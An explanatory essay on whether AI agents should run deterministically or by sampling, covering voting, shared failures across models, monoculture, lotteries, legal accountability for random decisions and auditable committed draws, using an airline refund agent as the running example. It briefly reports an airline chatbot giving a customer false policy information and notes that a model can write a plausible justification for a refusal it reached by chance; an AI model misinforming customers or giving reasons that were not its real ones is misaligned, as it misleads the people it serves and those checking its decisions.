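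A checker that can identify a correct answer does better than a vote. At r = 0.3, at least one of nine runs is right 96% of the time, but the vote is right only 10% of the time. Programmers often have such a checker, because they can run each candidate program against tests. The airline probably doesn't have one, and if ordinary software could identify the right refund decision, the airline could use that software instead of the agent.

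Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much voting improves the reliability of computer programs. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, formed groups from the rest and used each group's majority output. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five.

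They also calculated how much voting would have added if the programs had failed independently. Groups of five achieved 44% of that gain, and groups whose five programs all came from one model achieved only 24%. Most of the models were small or dated from 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably score higher without voting, so voting would add less.

### Several runs against one

*Stochastic CHAOS*, by Joshi and colleagues, is the fullest attack on deterministic inference. It makes four claims about running a model once at temperature zero:

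- It rewards a model for memorising how a benchmark phrases its questions.
- It hides abilities that appear only when the model tries several answers.
- It reduces many possible lines of reasoning to one, which may be a poor one.
- It makes a model look safer than it is, because rare harmful answers never appear.

To test the first claim, they gave 17 models four language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Each task also came in three reworded versions. Each model answered once at temperature zero, then ten times at temperature 0.7 with a majority vote. The score was the average accuracy on the reworded versions divided by the accuracy on the original, so a score of 1 means that rewording did not lower average accuracy. Voting raised the score for most models and tasks, although a few did better with a single run.

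The other experiments also compared one run with several, but they turned the several runs into a score in different ways.

| Task and model | One run at temperature zero | Several runs | How the runs became one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded language tasks, GPT-4o | 0.75 to 0.84 | 0.87 to 0.93 | Vote of ten |
| Detecting sentiment and sarcasm, most open models | – | 8 to 22 points higher | Vote of 16 |
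| Summaries that meet every instruction, LLaMA-3 | 48% | 64% | Best of eight |
| Reasoning problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% | Correct if any of 16 was correct |

The last two rows overstate the benefit of multiple runs. For the summaries, a program picked the best of eight using the same kinds of score that later measured success. One of those scores compared each summary with a reference written by a person, which a deployed agent would not have. For the reasoning problems, a model got credit if any of its 16 attempts was right. One of the three sets contains only yes-or-no questions, and 16 random guesses at such a question would include at least one right answer 99.998% of the time.

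There are also doubts about the data. The values in the table of reasoning results are captioned as "simulated", and the chart of accuracy on the sentiment and sarcasm tasks is labelled "placeholder". The models, which include LLaMA-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also old, so even sound figures would describe the models of 2023 and 2024. In the sentiment test, LLaMA-3 70B, one of the strongest open models, gained only about 5 points from voting, which suggests that voting helps less once a model's single answer is usually right. On the summaries, however, the stronger models gained more.

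#### Why a vote can be repeatable

A more basic problem with using the experiments as evidence against determinism is that they compare several runs with one. A model that gets ten attempts should usually beat the same model with one, and it costs about ten times as much to run. The advantage of more attempts is a good argument for exploring several answers, but it does not show that the exploration has to be unrepeatable.

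Suppose the airline runs its refund agent ten times on a batch-invariant server, with seeds 1 to 10, and takes a vote. The ten answers may all differ, but anyone who reruns the agent on that server with the same seeds and tool results will get the same ten answers and the same decision. If the seeds count as inputs, the procedure is deterministic. A fair test of repeatability would compare ten seeded runs on a batch-invariant server with ten unseeded runs on an ordinary one, and there is no obvious reason for their accuracy to differ.

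Joshi and colleagues would not call the seeded vote deterministic, because their strictest level of stability excludes sampling. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "deterministic" means. They accept that exact repetition is indispensable for debugging and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, but they object to making it the normal way to run and evaluate a model.

Voting can even make an agent's decisions less random. If the refund agent refuses a certain request 40% of the time, a majority vote of nine runs leads to a refusal 27% of the time, and a vote of 101 runs about 2% of the time. An operator that wants identical customers to get identical answers could use voting, although it would pay for many runs per decision.

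#### Rare failures

The fourth claim contains the paper's soundest point. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 3% of the time. At temperature zero, the model gives the same answer every time, so repeating the test might never reveal the harmful one. A tester who instead drew 32 random samples would have a 62% chance of seeing it at least once.

This is mainly an argument for testing an agent at the same settings it will run at. If customers will use the agent at temperature 0.7, a test at temperature zero doesn't measure the behavior they will see. If the agent does run at temperature zero on a repeatable server, it will never give the rare harmful answer to that exact prompt. But a different wording might make that answer the most likely one, so sampling at a higher temperature can still help the operator find where to look.

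### The same model at every firm

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many organisations making decisions with the same algorithm. The obvious fear is that one fault will affect them all at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without such a fault, because a more accurate algorithm can produce worse results overall once every firm adopts it.

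Suppose two firms each hire one person from the same three applicants, and chance decides which firm picks first. One applicant is excellent and the other two are equally ordinary. A human recruiter ranks the excellent one first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. An algorithm does better, ranking her first 60% of the time, second 16% and last 24%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they share one ranking, so the excellent applicant gets a job only if the algorithm ranks her first or second, which happens 76% of the time. If each firm uses its own recruiter, the first recruiter picks her half the time. When he misses her, the second recruiter compares her with only one ordinary applicant and prefers her 62.5% of the time. Overall, she gets a job in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 81% of cases, because the second recruiter can correct the first one's mistake.

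Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter, though, because the algorithm gives it a better chance of hiring the excellent applicant whichever method its rival uses. If the rival uses the algorithm, a firm's chance is 38% with the algorithm and 37.5% with a recruiter. If the rival uses a recruiter, the chances are 47% and 41%. But each firm's chance is lower when both use the algorithm (38%) than when both use recruiters (41%).

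The strongest objection is that the loss from monoculture may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms act selfishly on shared advice. It concludes that monoculture in such markets "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare, but leaves the question open for other market models. Because the result concerns total welfare, it doesn't rule out harm to an applicant whom every firm rejects.

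#### The person everyone refuses

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that an arbitrary decision by an algorithm is not usually a moral concern on its own. An employer that rejects an applicant for a silly reason has made a poor choice, but the applicant can still apply elsewhere. Arbitrariness becomes a moral concern when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same silly reason can then shut her out of a wide range of opportunities.

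Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same deterministic model on the same application, the chance is one in ten.

Critics can answer that independence only redistributes the harm. The ten employers make the same number of wrongful rejections either way, and a single shared mistake may be easier to find and correct. But ten rejections probably do more harm if they all fall on one person than if they are spread across ten people, since someone with nine offers loses little by missing a tenth. The objection is stronger if independence requires less accurate decisions, because the total number of mistakes then rises.

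It is also uncertain how often shared technology leads to shared refusals. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that systems trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people. Results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model and depended on how developers had adapted it.

### Lotteries for scarce goods

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that when there isn't enough of something for everyone who has a claim to it, the organisation should often allocate it partly by chance. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's view that a lottery respects every claim by giving each claimant a chance. If 100 families have a claim to ten homes, 90 must go without, but in a lottery any of them could have won. An algorithm that always picks the ten highest scores gives the family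 ranked 11th no chance, even if its score is only trivially lower.

They add that always choosing the same people stops organisations from learning. If no employer ever hires a certain kind of applicant, none will find out that its algorithm is wrong about those applicants.

The main objection to a lottery is that it can give the good to someone who needs it less. This matters more when the gap between the claims is larger. Suppose one hospital bed is free, and doctors expect it to add 10 years to one patient's life or 9.9 to another's. Tossing a coin would add an average of 0.05 fewer years than always choosing the first patient. If the second patient would gain only 4 years, the average loss would be 3 years. The case for a lottery is therefore strongest among people whose scores are too close for the algorithm to separate reliably.

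Their argument doesn't support random decisions about ordinary refunds, because the airline can pay every valid claim. It might support a draw for the last few seats on a rescue flight after a cancellation, but ordinary software should make the draw, not the language model. Whether a passenger who loses the draw has received an adequate justification is a separate question.

### Does sampling make mistakes independent?

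Sampling gives each run its own random numbers, but this makes mistakes independent only in a limited sense. Let q(x) again be the probability that an agent fails on request x, with an average of p over all requests. If two separate runs receive the same request, the probability that both fail is

E[q(x)²] = p² + Var(q(x)),

where the variance measures how much the failure probability differs between requests. The two runs fail together as rarely as independence predicts, with probability p², only if every request is equally hard. The researchers Eckhardt and Lee used similar reasoning in the 1980s to show that engineers can't simply assume that separately written programs will fail independently.

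The table shows four agents that each fail on 2% of requests overall.

| How the 2% arises | Two runs both fail | Ten runs all fail | A vote of nine fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2% chance on every request | 0.04% | Almost never | Almost never |
| A 50% chance on 4% of requests | 1% | 0.004% | 2% |
| An 80% chance on 2.5% of requests | 1.6% | 0.27% | 2.45% |
| Certain failure on 2% of requests | 2% | 2% | 2% |

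Sampling can help a customer whom every company might refuse, even when voting doesn't. If ten companies use an agent that fails half the time on hard requests, a customer with a hard request who tries all ten will almost certainly succeed with at least one. But a majority vote of nine runs is no better than a single run, and if the agent fails 80% of the time, the vote is worse. If the agent always fails on hard requests, sampling doesn't help either.

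Real agents probably have failures of all these kinds. In Khatchadourian's tests, repeated runs usually agreed on the final decision, so many of an agent's mistakes are likely to recur whatever the seed. A company that wants its random draws to differ from its competitors' can still keep its runs repeatable by using its own stored seeds.

#### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Long before language models existed, engineers tried to make programmers' mistakes independent. In a method called N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

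Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 tests, each program was run on a million more. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests.

But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. On two tests, eight of the 27 failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Programs from both universities shared faults.

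Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong in similar ways. They caution that their result comes from one small program and shows only that engineers who assume independent errors will expect too much from voting, not that voting is useless. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) conclude that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce shared faults.

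#### The same job for AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They had 23 models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 preliminary tests and went on to a million more. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

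Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so it needs the radius of the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in a line, with the outer two 2 units apart and the middle one 0.1 off the line, the smallest circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. Agents using models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

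Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two sound programs could easily outvote it. Voting helped much less against the shared mistake. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests, apparently because at least two of the programs had used the wrong circle.

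Choosing a better agent would have worked better than voting in this case, because none of the OpenAI Codex programs that passed the preliminary tests failed afterwards. But an operator couldn't have known this in advance, and the experiment covers only one specification. It also includes just one program per combination of agent, model and language, so it doesn't measure how much repeated samples from the same model differ.

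#### Metaphors about time

Models also produce similar outputs when there is no right answer. In an experiment reported in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The paper describes the results as two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver, and presents this sameness as a long-term threat to human creativity.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and found one dominant idea with many rare alternatives, not two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They object more broadly that the original study measured similarity against answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look different. Even answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas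 often counted as similar under the study's threshold. Nobody had collected human answers for comparison, so it's unclear whether people would have been more original.

Still, both studies found a great deal of repetition. The river appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' answers and in 90.2% of a set of responses that the original researchers supplied. All 750 newer answers came from random sampling at temperature 1 across three companies' models, yet most of them expressed the same idea.

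The code experiments are better evidence about failures than a shared metaphor is, because using the same metaphor isn't making the same mistake. The experiments also suggest that more varied text does not guarantee more varied mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. But when Nogueira and colleagues asked models for unconventional solutions, the programs still tended to fail on the same tests as before.

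#### Getting a real second opinion

Changing the model varies failures more than changing the seed or the prompt does, although many failures remain shared. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, failures overlapped least between strong models from different developers and most between weak models. The overlap grew on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, where a second opinion would be most useful.

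Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways in which several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent them, rather than relying on chance to make their backups different. An airline could do the same by collecting the refund requests its agent gets wrong and choosing a second check that handles those well. Running the same model again with a new seed would probably repeat many of the mistakes. Ordinary software that applies the fare rules could catch some of them, and staff could review the requests that depend on judgement.

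## Whether anyone can answer for a random choice

An airline that fills the last seats on a rescue flight by lottery can tell a losing passenger how the draw worked, but not why she lost and the man beside her won. Some people conclude that nobody can account for a random decision, however good the records are. They have a strong case when a person is entitled to a particular answer, as with a refund. But when several people have equal claims to something only some can have, an organisation can account for a random choice by defending the rule and showing that the draw was fair. A deterministic model doesn't remove the difficulty, because it can also settle a close case by something that isn't a reason.

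### An act without a reason

The argument against random decisions has four steps.

1. To account for an act, someone must give the reason for doing it rather than the alternative.
2. If a random draw decided between the two, nothing in favour of either one decided it.
3. So there is no reason for the act rather than the alternative.
4. So nobody can account for the act.

In the refund example, the agent refused the customer because it drew 0.83, a number that has nothing to do with her fare or her reason for cancelling. If the airline stored the seed, it can reproduce the draw, but this shows only that the agent decided her claim using an irrelevant number. The argument is therefore an objection to sampling itself, whether or not the sampling is repeatable.

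The first step confuses two meanings of "reason", the cause of a decision and its justification. If the fare rules clearly exclude the customer's ticket, the airline can justify the refusal by citing them, even though a random number caused it. The airline's mistakes are then the refunds it pays to other people with the same kind of ticket. If the rules clearly cover her ticket, the refusal is wrong whatever caused it, and the airline owes her the money. The argument is strongest when the rules leave the answer open, because the airline can then cite only the random draw.

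### Judges who tossed coins

Courts seem to accept the argument for their own decisions. In 1964 the English judge Lord Justice Diplock said that a judge "must not spin a coin or consult an astrologer" (LCCSA, *Weird cases*, 2014). *Randomization in Adjudication* (Samaha, 2009) collects cases of judges who broke this rule. New York's commission on judicial conduct barred one judge from office for tossing a coin to choose between a 20-day and a 30-day jail sentence.

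Helen Brown, a family judge in Michigan, had a more sympathetic case. A father and his children's grandparents couldn't agree on who should have the children on Christmas Eve and who on Christmas Day. Brown urged them to settle it themselves. When they failed, she found their arguments "equally compelling" and ordered a coin toss. The state's highest court censured her in 2003, in a case that also involved a separate charge.

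Samaha considers Brown's decision perfectly rational. Brown could explain why she used a coin, and both sides had an equal chance. The jail sentence is harder to defend. If nothing about the offence justified ten more days in jail, the judge had a reason to choose the shorter sentence and ignored it.

These cases support the argument less than they first appear to, because much of the concern was about the courts' reputation. Louisiana punished a judge for appearing to decide guilt by a coin toss, regardless of how the judge actually decided. Samaha also warns that a ban on chance may lead judges to claim more certainty than they have, or to let their biases break the tie. A language model can hide a toss-up even more easily. Whether it draws "approve" or "refuse", it can write a plausible letter defending that result, so a well-argued refusal doesn't show that the model refused for the reasons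 it gave.

#### Drawing the judge by lot

Most courts also use chance, by assigning cases to judges at random. If six of ten judges would rule for a claimant, she has a 60% chance of winning, the same as with the sampling refund agent. Samaha defends the practice partly by arguing that good judges are scarce and a lottery shares them out fairly.

That defence doesn't apply to the refund agent. A court can't put its best judge on every case, but an airline can use its best available procedure for every customer. It could run the agent several times and use the most common decision, or send difficult claims to staff. A litigant also gets written reasons from a judge who is responsible for them, and can usually appeal.

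### Lotteries that courts accept

Judges are much more tolerant when other public bodies use chance. Samaha found it nearly impossible to locate a case where a court struck down an official decision for being deliberately random. When he wrote, US law provided for lotteries to allocate certain visas and places at oversubscribed charter schools with federal grants. In Minneapolis, more than 2,000 valid applicants sought 20 firefighter jobs, and the city picked 800 at random for further tests. A state appeal court found this a fair way to save money.

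Some men with low numbers in the 1969 Vietnam draft lottery sued, arguing that it was not random enough. Officials had drawn birthdays from an urn to set the order of call-up, and the men claimed that nobody had mixed the urn properly, so birthdays late in the year were more likely to come out early. The judge refused to dismiss the case, holding that the president's order required equal probabilities, "approached as closely as reasonably possible under all the circumstances".

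These examples suggest a reply to the argument from reasons. Officials must answer for their decision to hold a lottery and for the way they ran it. People can ask why they used chance, who was in the pool, what the probabilities were and whether the draw was fair. The officials may have no good answer. From 1960 to 1987, for instance, the US government used lotteries to hand out some oil and gas leases. Winners often couldn't drill, so companies that could had to find them and buy the leases. Samaha thinks an auction would have been better.

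The reply only works if somebody chose to let chance decide. Samaha points out that deciding by lot always follows from an earlier decision to do so. But an airline may deploy an agent that samples at its default temperature without anyone having made that decision. If the agent refuses 40% of identical refund claims, nobody at the airline picked that figure or could say why it is better than 10%. The airline can answer for deploying the agent without checking how it behaves, but that would mean admitting carelessness rather than defending the refusal.

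### "Why did I lose?"

Even if the rule is well chosen, the refused customer can object that she asked about her own claim and the airline only told her about its policy.

Suppose 1,000 customers claim refunds, 600 of the claims are valid, and the airline pays 600 claims chosen at random. It pays about the right total, but on average it refuses 240 valid claims and pays 240 invalid ones. None of the customers wrongly refused would accept the correct total as a justification. There is a similar objection in American law to deciding claims in bulk. *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications* (Abramowicz, 2025) describes the US Supreme Court as fundamentally opposed to determining liability or damages from statistical models without individual evidence.

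A related objection is that like cases should be treated alike. When several Supreme Court justices condemned the death penalty as it operated in 1972, they compared it to a lottery, partly because they could see no meaningful difference between the people sentenced to death and the people spared. A lottery is designed to treat similar people differently. Samaha notes that a lottery treats everyone in the pool alike before the draw, when their chances are equal, but that the principle doesn't settle whether to compare people before or after the draw.

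That choice should depend on whether equal results were possible. Two parents can't both have the children on Christmas Eve, so an equal chance may be the closest they can get to equal treatment. The airline can pay every valid refund, so an equal chance of being paid is a poor substitute.

### A fixed answer without a reason

Deterministic agents are open to the same objection when two options are nearly tied. Suppose that for one customer the agent scores "approve" at 2.000 and "refuse" at 1.999. At temperature zero, on a server that gives repeatable results, it will approve her request every time. A second customer has the same claim but words it slightly differently, and the scores are reversed, so the agent will refuse him every time. Customers with identical claims can therefore get different decisions, even though identical messages always get the same one. The airline can no more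 justify the difference by his choice of words than by a random number. If inference is not repeatable, rounding differences could also decide such a case.

Samaha calls a decision rule "orthogonally random" if it has no connection to any sound basis for the decision. One of his examples is a New York police programme that searched the bag of every nth subway passenger at a checkpoint. The rule is fixed, but it doesn't depend on anything about the passengers. A deterministic agent's choice in a near-tie fits this description.

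With a fixed answer, engineers can find the quirk and correct it, but until they do, the same people keep losing. If the agent slightly disfavors messages from people still learning English, one of them could make ten borderline claims and lose all ten. If a fair draw decided each claim, the chance of losing all ten would be less than one in a thousand.

Human judges also face near-ties. Legal scholar Leo Katz and economist Alvaro Sandroni argue in *The Judging Game* (Katz and Sandroni, 2022) that people tend to settle clear disputes out of court, and that the remaining cases often depend on small shifts in a judge's perceptions, which they regard as equivalent to a coin toss. This is a theoretical model, not a measurement. Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025) presents it as a description of a healthy legal system. If the model is right, a strict demand for a decisive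 reason would also count against many careful human rulings.

#### Choosing who wins a tie

Courts usually settle ties by a rule that fixes in advance who wins. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If an appeal court splits equally, the lower court's ruling stands. The losing side then gets a reason for losing, which is that the evidence was balanced and the law puts the burden of proof on it.

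An airline could likewise decide that the customer wins close cases. To help identify them, it could run the agent ten times with different seeds, treat any split closer than eight to two as a close case, and either pay the claim or pass it to staff. This wouldn't catch errors that the agent makes on every run. Samaha also notes that the boundary of a tie can be as unclear as the original question, and a customer whose runs split eight to two might have got seven to three with other seeds. Still, the airline would have chosen whom to favour in doubtful cases and could defend that choice.

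### Three answers from Copilot

Courts have recently dealt with AI output that varies from run to run. In *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), a New York case, the beneficiary of a family trust argued that his aunt, the trustee, should have sold a house in the Bahamas years earlier. His expert witness estimated the loss and used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check the calculations. The expert could not remember what he had asked Copilot or say what sources it had used or how it had reached its answer.

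Judge Jonathan Schopf used a court computer to ask Copilot what $250,000 invested in a certain fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021, and got $949,070.97. The same question on two other court computers produced $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, but Schopf wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called Copilot's reliability into question.

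The judge's suspicion was reasonable, because the question has only one right answer for any fixed set of assumptions about dividends and fees, so at least two of the three figures must have been wrong. But a deterministic chatbot could have given the same wrong figure three times, and the judge would have had no warning. Determinism also wouldn't have let anyone check the expert's own use of Copilot, since he hadn't kept the prompt.

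The variation didn't decide the case, because Schopf had already rejected the expert's calculations for other reasons, including that they began in 2004, more than three years before the trust owned the house. He also contrasted Copilot with TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program that New York's highest court accepted in 2022 after experts had explained its mathematics at a full hearing and cited peer-reviewed studies. TrueAllele uses random sampling, so its results can vary slightly between runs. A court can therefore accept some variation if experts can show how the method works and how far to trust it.

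Schopf ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that courts should hold a hearing before admitting it. Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, objects to a special rule for AI, arguing that experts already have to show their method, whether they use a spreadsheet or a chatbot.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The Canadian chatbot ruling mentioned earlier shows that a tribunal may need to know very little about a program to hold a company responsible for it. According to Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot answered that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

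Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Moffatt's evidence of the chatbot's answer was a screenshot. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of program the chatbot was, and the case didn't depend on whether it would give the same answer again. Rivers asked whether the airline had taken enough care, which depends on how it built and checked the chatbot. He didn't need to know why the chatbot had made the false statement. Other courts don't have to follow this small-claims decision, but it suggests that a company can be liable for a single unrepeatable answer, and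 that its best defence would be evidence of careful testing.

### Proposed rules on machine-generated evidence

American rule-makers have considered repeatability as one factor among several. In August 2025, a committee of the federal courts published a draft Rule 707 for comment. It would apply when a party presents AI output without an expert witness and the same output from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied.

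The committee revised the draft in May 2026, according to its chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The notes to the new version suggest that a judge consider what records the system keeps, "whether the output can be reproduced or audited", independent evaluations, and tests in similar circumstances. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence. But a party could overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and show that it has a low error rate.

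Under the draft, a good overall record would therefore sometimes be enough, without a reason for the individual output. This is easier to accept for evidence than for a verdict, because a judge or jury still has to weigh the evidence and decide the case.

The rule may never take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee didn't advance the revised version, and in June 2026 the committee above it sent the proposal back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed.

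In England, the emphasis is on disclosure and human judgement. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council recommended in November that experts disclose any use of AI for a significant part of a report. The High Court judge Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the group behind the proposal, said it was mainly meant to allow effective scrutiny of the evidence. She expects experts to describe their method and confirm that AI was suitable for it, but to name the tool only in exceptional cases. In a 2026 family case, a social worker had used Copilot to help write parenting assessments, and the judge felt unable to give them much weight. Smith's deeper worry is that experts will let an AI agent form their opinions. Making the agent deterministic wouldn't ease that worry, since the opinion still wouldn't be the expert's own.

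### When a good rule is enough

When a rule or the evidence entitles someone to a particular answer, the organisation must be able to give an individual reason, showing that the result follows from the facts of that person's case. This applies to refunds that the fare rules promise, findings of guilt, and welfare benefits for everyone who qualifies. If the facts are evenly balanced, it needs a rule, chosen beforehand, that determines who wins. A random draw is a bad way to settle such claims, even if the organisation has recorded the seed.

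A defensible rule is enough to justify a random choice when people have equal claims to something scarce and indivisible, such as the last seats on a rescue flight. A passenger who loses the draw can fairly ask who was in it and how the airline ran it. Once she has good answers, the airline has nothing more to explain about her case, because it didn't judge her claim to be weaker than anyone else's.

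A rule is also enough to justify the choice of whom to inspect, but not what the inspector then decides. Samaha cites a US Supreme Court justice's view that police who can't stop every speeding driver may choose at random which ones to stop. A speeding driver has no good complaint about being the one chosen, but the officer still needs evidence of her speed to give her a ticket. Similarly, the airline can choose by lot which medical certificates to check, but if it rejects one as a forgery, it must be able to tell the customer what was wrong with it.

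## Random choices that can be checked afterwards, and fixed limits on actions

An airline that randomly chooses which medical certificates to check can prove afterwards that it didn't single anyone out, as long as it committed to the draw beforehand. Forgers still can't predict which certificates it will check. The proof is simple if ordinary software makes the draw, but much harder if the language model does, because an auditor then also has to verify the model's calculations. The airline can also let the model's outputs vary and put a fixed check between the model and its tools. Such a check can stop an agent from paying too much or paying the wrong account, but it can't detect a wrong refusal that stays within every limit.

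### Tying the operator to a draw

To make a draw that nobody can predict but an auditor can check later, an operator takes five steps.

1. It generates a long random number, the key, and keeps it secret.
2. It publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the key. Nobody can work out the key from the commitment, and the operator can't later find a different key that matches it.
3. For each case, a program mixes the key with the case identifier, such as a ticket number, to get a number between 0 and 1.
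4. That number picks the action according to probabilities the operator has already stated. If action A has a probability of 25% and B 75%, numbers below 0.25 pick A and the rest pick B, so 0.62 picks B.
5. After closing the cases, the operator shows the key to an auditor, who checks it against the commitment and recomputes every draw.

In symbols, the number is

u = F(key, case identifier),

where F is a keyed hash function, which scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that the results look random to anyone without the key. The choice is deterministic if the key counts as an input.

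The auditor can recompute thousands of draws in moments on an ordinary computer, without a GPU or a copy of the language model. A customer also can't get a new draw by sending her claim again, because the same ticket number always gives the same result.

The commitment has to cover the probabilities as well as the key. Otherwise, the airline could later claim that A had the 75% chance, and the same 0.62 would then pick A.

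### Procedural regularity

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed most of the parts of this design. They wanted authorities to be able to demonstrate procedural regularity, which means deciding every case under the same rules, fixed in advance. It has four conditions:

- The authority uses the same rule for every decision.
- It settles and records the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect.
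- Someone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random input.

The third condition resembles the demand for deterministic agents, but Kroll and colleagues allow random choices and count the seed among the inputs.

They argue that publishing everything about a random process isn't enough to make it accountable. Suppose a program is meant to approve a random 99% of requests and refuse the rest. An official could refuse a personal enemy and call it bad luck, and no one could disprove this from the source code.

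Their main example is the lottery through which the United States offers about 50,000 immigration visas a year. The lottery software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw and get the same winners. Some applicants suspected that officials favoured certain people. Winners could also face reprisals at home if people there believed the visa was a reward for secretly helping the US government. But publishing the applications would have exposed everyone who applied.

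Kroll and colleagues suggest that the State Department publish commitments to its software and to the applications, and take a seed from a public ceremony or outside organisations. It would then use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that the committed software, run on the committed applications, produced the announced winners. The proof would not easily show that all the applicants were real, so an official could enter invented people and give their winning places to someone else.

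Kim's reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), argues that such tools can't guarantee the absence of bias, because bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code. Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good. An airline could commit to checking only certificates from doctors in poor countries, draw fairly among those, and still meet all four conditions. The commitment would at least give an auditor firm evidence of what the rule was.

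### Ways to rig the draw

An operator can cheat by trying many keys before it commits to one. Suppose the airline checks 30% of certificates, and an employee wants to protect ten friends whose ticket numbers he already knows. The chance that a random key selects none of them is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, so he would need to try about 35 keys on average, which takes a computer far less than a second.

The remedy is to mix in a random value that nobody at the airline controls and that appears only after the commitment:

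u = F(key, public value, case identifier).

The employee can no longer tell which keys will help his friends. Kroll and colleagues mention the random numbers that the US standards agency NIST publishes every few minutes, but note some people distrust them because the agency once approved a random-number generator with a suspected back door. They recommend combining several sources, which could include a number each applicant chooses.

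Staff could also manipulate the identifiers. If the airline numbers claims as it processes them, an employee who knows the key can wait until a favourable number comes up. Using the ticket number avoids this, because it existed before the claim.

#### Keys that leak or disappear

Anyone who gets the key too early can predict every remaining draw. Kroll and colleagues describe an American lottery association employee who installed software on the computer that made the draws and used what he learned to buy winning tickets. An airline could limit the damage by using a new key every month and disclosing it only after that month's claims close. If a customer needs proof sooner, the airline could use a verifiable random function, a cryptographic method that proves one result without revealing the key.

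An operator that dislikes what the key would show might claim to have lost it. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could then punish the operator and assume the worst, much as courts can when someone destroys evidence.

### Checking a model's own random choices

If the probabilities are stated in a rule, the auditor's results should match the provider's exactly. But if the language model samples its decision, rounding can make an honest provider's output differ from the auditor's even with the same seed. The auditor then has to decide whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from a different model.

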